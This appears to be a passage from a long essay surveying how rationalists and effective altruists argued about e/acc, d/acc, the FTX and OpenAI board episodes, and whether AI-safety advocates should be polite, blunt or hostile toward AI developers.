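Verdon eventually debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and wants much tighter limits on AI development. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* consists mostly of Mowshowitz's detailed, timestamped notes. He thought the exchange was fair and civil, with a moderator who rarely stepped in. Both participants called it a good discussion afterwards.

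Most of the debate concerned Verdon's views. Mowshowitz was surprised by how much Verdon's and Leahy's worldviews overlapped with each other and with his own. He also thought Verdon asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which lacked good answers. At one point Verdon briefly admitted that he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he simply wanted a different universe from everyone else. A debate is more likely than a manifesto to draw out such an admission.

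According to Mowshowitz, Verdon would make a reasonable claim, switch to a much stronger one, and then switch back. Mowshowitz was an opponent, but he had written down what was said and when.

The debate was civil while it was being recorded, but afterward Verdon said on Twitter that Leahy had been grandstanding and had called for violence. Leahy had been explaining that a society limits competition and that the state's monopoly on force backs those limits. Mowshowitz thought the remark was a tactical mistake because it was so easy to misuse, but that it neither threatened nor encouraged violence. He was glad to have studied one such debate closely and saw "no need to ever do it again".

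The comments under his post were mostly about manner. One LessWrong reader disliked Leahy's "culture war-esque public persona", doubted that it would help AI safety, and preferred the friendlier style of researchers at Open Philanthropy. Another wanted only the calmest and most polished speakers to represent the cause, citing a scientist in the film *Don't Look Up* who loses her temper on television. A third reader downvoted that comment for drawing a lesson from fiction. One commenter feared that the AI safety side was picking up culture-war habits too. None of these readers reported that the debate had changed anyone's mind about AI.

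### Bargaining

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had offered a compromise in November 2023. His proposal, d/acc, would selectively speed up technologies that help people defend themselves or that spread power more widely, such as pandemic protection and more secure software. Someone who loves technology can support this without wanting every AI company to go as fast as it can.

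Mowshowitz welcomed d/acc as a promising path from a credible messenger, and reported that people had embraced it quite widely. He already agreed with many accelerationists about nuclear power and most other inventions, so the two sides had much common ground. But d/acc leaves the hardest case unsolved, because improving defences against human attackers offers no way to control an AI that is smarter than its makers. Mowshowitz had also made his own "trade offer", and complained that the other side had answered with more personal attacks.

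The 2024 EA Forum essay gives a reason to doubt that defence can keep up even against people. An attacker moves first and can keep trying, while a defender has to choose the right protection and may not survive a single failure. Some technologies can also serve both defence and attack. A laser that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also be aimed at Earth, and since large asteroids almost never hit Earth, building the laser might increase the danger. These are good reasons to choose defensive projects carefully, but they aren't arguments against better vaccines.

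Some accelerationists would at least discuss terms. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one "pro-AI" commenter opposed any ban on AI but called safety research very important. This commenter would more or less accept rules requiring certain safety practices, but would prefer that insurers impose them. Another commenter described radical leftists who want powerful AI to spread quickly so that a few companies can't monopolise it, and thought them closer to d/acc than to e/acc. A bargain with the first commenter or with these leftists would be quite different from one with Verdon.

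### Keeping them out

Another response was to stop inviting accelerationists. In *Do I count as e/acc for exclusion purposes?*, the LessWrong user denyeverywhere wrote of hearing that hosts in and around Berkeley commonly kept e/acc supporters out of rationalist events because of their philosophy. The user asked whether the rule applied to them, because they didn't want to sneak into anyone's party.

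The user Denyeverywhere thought that AGI was nowhere near and that AI posed no extinction risk for the foreseeable future. In their view, regulating it now would be like setting up a nuclear regulator in Victorian times, decades before anyone could build a reactor. This made Denyeverywhere "functionally e/acc", because they had no wish to stop the accelerationists, but also "theoretically decel", because they would sympathise with restraint if AGI were close.

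One reader replied that hosts objected mainly to the belief that human extinction is acceptable or even desirable, and asked the user, Denyeverywhere, for their view of it. Denyeverywhere called extinction an acceptable risk, added that the end of the Neanderthals had been an acceptable outcome too, and said it felt silly to take the question too seriously. That answer would not have settled whether a host should admit Denyeverywhere.

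Another reader judged the user's position compatible with e/acc by consulting Mowshowitz's list of the views people combined under the label. Some of the people it describes accept extinction, while others don't believe in AGI, fear that regulation will lead to tyranny, hope that AI will let them live forever, or just enjoy being provocative on Twitter. Mowshowitz had drawn up the list for nearly the opposite purpose, to persuade people with reasonable views to drop the label and state those views instead.

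It is also unclear how much exclusion took place. One reader mentioned a party with a ban, and another replied that we can learn "approximately nothing" about the wider scene from a single unusual party. Someone from outside Berkeley knew of no rule firsthand, but said that nearly all the rationalists they knew held e/acc in contempt, and that they themselves wouldn't feel entirely comfortable at a party with a lot of e/accs. Hosts may invite whom they like, but excluding e/accs may also keep away people with milder views, and denyeverywhere wrote that merely having to ask had made them less keen to come.

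### Was there a movement to answer?

*The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, opened on 26 March 2026. In *“The AI Doc” is coming out March 26*, the rationalists Bensinger and Beckeck strongly recommended it as excellent and hoped it would alert policymakers. The film also gave a good deal of time to optimists, notably Verdon. After watching it, Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, wondered why film-makers kept treating e/acc as the main opposition.

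In *What is up with e/acc* (2026), posted on her blog and LessWrong by late June, she suspected that the movement "barely exists". The three or so supporters she had spoken to each had their own unorthodox views. The optimists in the film said that AI could cure diseases and that technology had generally been good, which nearly everyone in AI safety also believes. E/acc seemed to her to hold at some times that AI would be powerful enough to destroy us and deserved to, and at other times that it would be too unimpressive to worry about.

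Grace thought e/acc looked bigger than it was because it upset its targets, who therefore remembered it, while trolls enjoyed playing the villain and journalists wanted a colourful opponent. She guessed that the real opposition was more like an OpenAI employee who had heard of AI risk but had never got around to thinking about it.

Some LessWrong readers agreed. One recalled large e/acc meet-ups in London that had since stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names. Another thought the movement had faded because it gave its members nothing to do except post. In 2023 the writer Alexey Guzey predicted that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. If these impressions are accurate, his prediction looks roughly right for the label.

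A self-described supporter whom Verdon had inspired disagreed. This person knew quite a few others on X (formerly Twitter) and said the movement seemed not to exist because it was decentralised and many members didn't use the name. Another reader thought there were far more believers than Grace supposed, since anyone who considers the extinction risk negligible has an obvious reason to want AI sooner. But someone else pointed out that agreeing with the manifesto requires more than this, including faith in a "technocapital singularity", which many AI optimists don't expect. The size of the group depends on the definition, as it does with "doomer".

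The most substantial reply came from a reader who said Grace had left out the main argument. If superintelligence will cure diseases and end scarcity, every year of delay means more deaths, so a person who thinks the risk is small should want to hurry. The reader had also heard supporters argue for speed even when p(doom) is high, if no safety measure can lower it. The first argument is coherent, but its strength depends almost entirely on how large the risk is. The second assumes that further research and regulation are useless, and even then someone who expects a catastrophe might prefer it to come later.

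One reader of Grace's blog was harsher, calling e/acc's promoters "useful idiots" whom venture capitalists had exploited and critics had singled out as an easy target. A LessWrong commenter described e/acc more neutrally as one of several "on ramps" into an alliance for faster AI, whose members need to share that goal but can have different reasons for it. If so, even a perfect refutation of the manifesto would leave most of the alliance in place.

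## What did they criticise in their own tone and conduct?

Rationalists and effective altruists also argued about their own behaviour. Some of the criticism was about power: the trust effective altruists had placed in Sam Bankman-Fried, and the part two directors with EA ties played in firing Sam Altman. The rest was about how people talked about AI companies and the people who run them. Complaints about tone were appearing on LessWrong by May 2023, six months before OpenAI's board fired Altman, so the firing can't have been their only cause.

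### Opposite lessons from FTX and OpenAI

In January 2024 Scott Alexander, who calls himself part of the effective altruist movement, compared its two worst disasters. His essay *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* lists the lessons that people urged on effective altruists after FTX collapsed, then the lessons they drew from the OpenAI board's failure a year later, each of which contradicted an earlier one.

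| After FTX (November 2022) | After the OpenAI board (November 2023) |
|---|---|
| Call out a star chief executive's deception quickly, even without proof | Don't accuse a star chief executive of deception without proof |
| Companies need strong boards, and FTX had no board at all | Overly strong boards are dangerous and shouldn't rock the boat |
| In a scandal, keep quiet until a good lawyer tells you to speak | In a scandal, give your side at once or everyone will turn on you |
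| Do the right thing instead of scheming for the best outcome | Doing the right thing isn't enough, because directors who neglect corporate politics lose |

Alexander accepted that effective altruists had "screwed up both times". He objected to drawing a large lesson from a single case, because people who do this swing from one mistake to the opposite one. He thought it takes experience of many cases to judge how many warning signs justify an accusation.

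His main illustration is about pandemics. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely: that laboratory leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades, or in 10% of them. The overall chance of such a pandemic is then 21.5% per decade. If one happens, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the 33% theory:

P(33% theory | leak) = (0.5 × 0.33) / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.77

The chance of another leak pandemic in the next decade rises to about 28% after a leak, but would have fallen to about 20% without one. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban risky research at 28% should probably also ban it at 20%. By the same reasoning, an effective altruist who already knew that rich donors sometimes turn out to be frauds had little to learn from FTX.

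The argument only works for people whose estimates were sensible to begin with. Alexander makes an exception for events that reveal a deeper flaw in someone's model of the world, and FTX may have been one. In *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* (2023), the journalist Garrison Lovely recounts how early employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm tried to force him out in April 2018 over his dishonesty and risk-taking. They failed, resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he remained a trustee of its US branch until 2019. Because the Centre kept him on after that warning, it has reason to re-examine its own judgement rather than blame only bad luck.

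The paired lessons also conflict less than they appear to in the table. Bankman-Fried had good reason to listen to a lawyer because he was heading for a criminal trial, while OpenAI's directors had to persuade employees who wanted to know why their boss was gone. A board could also follow both lessons in the first row by investigating early and presenting its evidence when it acts.

The EA Forum user bern (2024) reposted Alexander's list there on 18 January and called it particularly good. One reader downvoted the post, calling the list "an annoying strawman" of criticisms of EA and saying that its attitude to critics was counterproductive. The reader liked the rest of the essay and agreed with its general point. The complaint has some force, because Alexander had shortened each criticism to a slogan, and slogans contradict one another more easily than full arguments do.

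### Playing politics with Altman

Soon after the firing, the cryptographer Wei Dai suggested on the EA Forum that EA had tried to "play politics" with Altman and OpenAI. By his account, effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without good reason to trust him, and then mostly avoided criticising him. Toner had even apologised for mild criticism in an academic paper. Then the board fired him without warning. Dai wasn't sure whether EA should get better at playing politics or do less of it and stick to principles.

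One participant argued in reply that the directors had been in a weak position all along. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, recruited its staff and designed the board that could fire him, so he had given effective altruists whatever power they had there. The participant said this also explained why the directors trusted him for so long, since a man who wanted total control was unlikely to give it away, and thought Altman had been sincere but changed his mind once the company became enormously valuable. Dai answered that the directors could have prepared for this by asking early on why he had handed over power, or by insisting that staff be free to criticise the company in public. Another participant thought people worried about extinction should be honest with the public and leave organisational politics to others, because such politics is corrupting and they are bad at it.

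On LessWrong, one commenter held Toner to a higher standard than Altman. The commenter believed she owed her career largely to a movement that advertised its honesty, and said that if she had answered Altman's deception with her own, she "did not honor the EA name". The commenter gave no evidence that she had deceived anyone. A reader disputed that she owed her career largely to EA, tracing her board seat to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. The commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had grown out of the EA movement.

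A commenter in the same discussion offered a kinder explanation, which was inexperience. Three of the four directors had probably never seen how a multibillion-dollar company is run at the top, and most of them barely knew one another. The commenter was willing to bet that, apart from Toner and McCauley, no two of them had spent more than ten hours together. People who have to agree on every word will struggle to explain themselves quickly. This was an outsider's guess, but it fits WilmerHale's later finding that the board had acted hastily.

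Lovely thought EA was getting too much of the blame. He was answering the news site Semafor, which had partly blamed the botched firing on the movement's insularity and lack of practical expertise. Semafor counted D'Angelo among three directors with deep ties to EA, but its evidence was mainly his business connections with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. Lovely searched the EA Forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. He also pointed out that D'Angelo and Sutskever had each co-founded a company worth billions, so half the people who fired Altman were neither business novices nor closely tied to EA.

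Counting forum mentions is a crude way to measure someone's sympathies, but it is better evidence than Semafor offered for D'Angelo. It doesn't clear Toner and McCauley, who took part in the same hasty decision. Lovely also thought EA had something to learn. He criticised its fondness for heroic individuals, which had helped it to "end up lionizing a con artist", and wanted it to invest in institutions that can survive a bad leader. Events at OpenAI were discouraging for that advice, because the board had the legal power to remove Altman, yet he was back within days with Microsoft's support. When he rejoined the board in March 2024, a reader of the EA Forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* judged that he had gained very strong control of the company but badly damaged his reputation in the process.

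### Did the good outweigh the scandals?

Alexander had defended the movement more directly in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (November 2023), published shortly after Altman's return to OpenAI. He complained that critics remembered only two things about effective altruists, their support for Bankman-Fried and the "corporate coup" at OpenAI. He credited the movement with saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and with persuading farms to move 400 million chickens out of cages. He estimated that it was saving about 50,000 lives a year, compared with about 44,000 for ending gun deaths, melanoma and AIDS in the United States and preventing one attack the size of 9/11.

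Alexander considered the scandals "comparatively minor" next to this and wasn't sure they cancelled out the good of saving even one life. His total is a rounded estimate based on figures from anti-malaria charities and the charity evaluator GiveWell. His critics on the EA Forum mostly accepted the estimate but criticised the comparison.

One of them noted that many leading effective altruists consider AI the most important cause, and judged the essay by that standard. With about eight billion people alive,

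200,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000025, or 0.0025%

So a change of 0.0025 percentage points in the risk of extinction matters as much as all those lives, even ignoring future generations. Firing Altman could easily have changed the risk by more than that, in either direction. The critic had similar doubts about some of the achievements Alexander credited to EA, such as helping to found Anthropic and developing the training method behind ChatGPT, because they may have hastened dangerous AI. The critic still thought EA had probably done more good than harm, but did not think the essay showed it.

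Another reader complained that Alexander counted small benefits, such as a few hundred donated kidneys, but left out small harms, such as sexual harassment and groups that had become cultish. The reader also said that many of the donors would have given money to good causes anyway. Defenders answered that the missing scandals were tiny compared with the lives saved, and that Alexander was addressing people who cared about present-day lives rather than the far future. That is a reasonable defence of his choice of audience, but the list is still one-sided, because anyone who includes the kidneys should include harms of a similar size. Alexander later admitted a mistake, and the first critic said this dealt with part of the criticism.

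### A plea for niceness

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, the researcher Andrew Critch (2023) asked for more empathy between the sides and less vilification of OpenAI. He gave humanity only about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years, but he thought OpenAI had helped the public understand AI by releasing products that were useful and visibly fallible. Critics found OpenAI easy to attack because it said and released so much, and Critch feared that other companies would learn from this to say less about the dangers.

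Critch recalled that between roughly 2015 and 2020, many AI safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. He thought LeCun's public opinions about AI risk had since become much worse, and he held the rude advocates partly responsible. He regretted not objecting sooner. This is one person's memory of a long series of exchanges, and LeCun might have become just as dismissive if everyone had been polite.

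Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* ends with a request to be nice to people even when disagreeing with them about extinction. He didn't think this ruled out harsh policies, and in the same post he wanted regulators to stop Microsoft from training large AI models at all. One LessWrong reader replied that OpenAI might well be getting more than its share of abuse, but that judging the company fairly still meant considering its decision to work with Microsoft.

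In 2023, a commenter on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, called him terrible at public relations and feared that his Time article would polarise an issue that had so far stayed out of party politics. The commenter also said Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes on data centres, but withdrew this after another reader pointed out that it was false. The airstrikes he proposed were not nuclear, though he accepted "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. A third participant thought the distinction unimportant and called the proposal "deranged".

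### Was tribalism worse on one side?

About two weeks after the board fired Altman, the rationalist Eli Tyre observed that tribalism had risen sharply on all sides of discussions of AI risk. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the remark in his newsletter and called it "very true", especially on Twitter. He admitted that some of the people worried about extinction were being tribal too, but he did not accept that the effect was "remotely" symmetrical. He wrote that accelerationists had mostly been equating anyone who feared advanced AI with terrorists, cultists and crazies.

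Tyre reported an impression and Mowshowitz reported what he saw in his own Twitter feeds, but neither counted anything. Mowshowitz was also one of the people under attack, so he would naturally notice insults to his own side. He may still have been right, since e/acc's founder and other prominent accelerationists did publicly compare their opponents to terrorists. Settling the question would require people to rate a fair sample of posts from both camps without knowing who wrote them. Mowshowitz said he would expect the unworried to behave just as badly if there were no good reason to fear AI, so their behaviour was no evidence about the danger.

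One LessWrong reader thought the newsletter contained an example of tribalism on the worried side. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber had called humanity a small stepping stone, "not the last one", towards greater complexity in the universe, and Critch had taken this as approval of human extinction. The reader said there was nothing about extinction in the quotation and wished people were "a tad more hesitant to accuse others of wanting omnicide". Others found older interviews, including one in which Schmidhuber predicted that advanced AIs would pay about as much attention to humans as humans pay to ants. That suggests indifference to humanity's future more than a wish to end it, so the reader's complaint was at least partly fair.

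### Too timid?

Others thought their community was too polite or too quiet. *Why doesn’t EA denounce OpenAI?*, a question on the EA Forum, warned that silence about the company made the movement look hypocritical and irresponsible. In a later comment there, Dai proposed trying to make OpenAI and Altman "toxic" to invest in or do business with, so that other labs would have a reason to govern themselves better. He added that people could over-correct by focusing on OpenAI and forgetting its rivals. Another forum user thought EA already seemed to be in "war mode" against Altman and feared it would alienate the whole industry, to which someone replied that war mode is sometimes appropriate.

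Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that people worried about AI, himself included, had deliberately avoided alerting governments until recently because they expected officials either to laugh or to want powerful AI for themselves.

Nate Soares of MIRI attacked this habit in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), accusing many people in his community of being "far too cowardly", above all in Washington. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest statement was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a much greater worry.

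Soares also criticised friends who had helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised them to write openly about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of them concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too mild to make sense, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He acknowledged that the veto fitted both explanations.

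His new evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he had written with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most politicians and most people working in AI declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they wrote to answered. The result shows that a blunt message can win over some serious people, but it is little evidence that a blunt bill would pass. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements but noted that courage might not have worked in 2023 just because it worked in 2025.

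Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, commented on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that he thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. He also warned that when a speaker treats a claim as obvious, listeners who don't find it obvious feel unable to ask why. Soares replied that officials had been surprisingly receptive as early as the summer of 2023. As he remembered it, he had never promised that a franker bill would be more likely to pass, only that it would do more for public understanding.

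Another commenter had a different reason for hesitating to say that AI development "should stop". Leftists in Iran had good reason to say that the Shah's regime should end, but they did not get the replacement they wanted. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 25%, a badly designed halt could make things worse, so that person can be frank about the danger and still sound less certain than Soares would like.

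Soares used "courage" to mean stating the content plainly, not taking an aggressive tone, and he gave examples of how to say alarming things to a senator politely. His advice is therefore compatible with Critch's. A moderator who promoted the post on LessWrong regretted sometimes being too cautious about their own views.

### Calling people evil

In the comments on Soares's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued for going much further. He said that people who believe AI companies are endangering everyone's children must also denounce the individuals responsible as evil, and ostracise them until they repent and blow the whistle on their employers. Otherwise, he said, the public will conclude that the warnings aren't sincere. He credited moral stigma with much of the success of the campaigns against slavery and landmines, and complained that rationalists went easy on AI researchers because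 they saw them as part of their own tribe.

Several readers agreed that AI developers' work was terrible but objected to calling the developers evil. One quoted a Talmudic story in which a rabbi's wife tells him to pray for an end to sins, not sinners, and argued that people branded as evil find it harder to change sides gradually. Another compared Miller's plan to the tactics of militant vegans who call meat-eaters murderers and are ignored. A third reader replied that almost everyone eats meat but very few people build advanced AI, so the public could condemn AI developers without condemning itself.

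Boaz Barak, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, was one of the people the stigma was meant to deter. He said that it would not work on him and that it made him less willing to talk to people who held such views. He was especially angry that the discussion had turned to Adolf Eichmann, because much of his extended family was killed in the Holocaust. Barak is one person and had an obvious interest in the matter, but the other participants were guessing how someone in his position would react.

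The argument resumed in 2026 with the LessWrong post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, which claimed that some people raising awareness of AI risk were increasing that risk by telling powerful groups that they were enemies. In the extreme case, if Alice believes that Bob's goals are the exact opposite of hers, she will see every gain for him as a loss for her and have no reason to look for a deal. The more people expect their goals to conflict, the fewer deals they will try to make, even when good ones exist.

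The public example was a tweet in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The author doubted the claim but was more troubled that hardly anyone had asked whether it was wise to set military leaders against AI developers. The author guessed that perhaps hundreds of people were promoting enmity to some degree, but most of the evidence came from private conversations that outsiders can't check.

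One of Yudkowsky's defenders read the tweet as a warning to political leaders in general that AI companies meant to take their power. If the companies already treat governments as enemies, he or she argued, a government that fails to notice is worse off. Another pointed to the bad relations between Altman and Dario Amodei, and said that policymakers attend summits wrongly assuming the two can cooperate, and that tactful silence keeps them from finding out. A third said that no compromise is possible with people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity, and that they "absolutely are enemies".

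The author replied to the first defender that Yudkowsky had also been attacking Hegseth's position, and that the tweet had therefore made each camp more hostile to the other. A reader who shared this worry thought the tweet might lead governments to restrict AI companies' safety measures in the name of sovereignty, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky wants. Nobody in the exchange could show how the tweet had affected Hegseth or anyone else.

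Another reader thought LessWrong users had become so sure of themselves that they called people evil for estimating a risk differently, and that this repelled the AI researchers they most needed to persuade. Someone replied that the complaint was about a single commenter, and that other readers had heavily disagreed with that person. One participant wanted researchers to stop making AI more capable, and offered to explain why to any who were willing to talk, in a way that was "kind and open and understanding".
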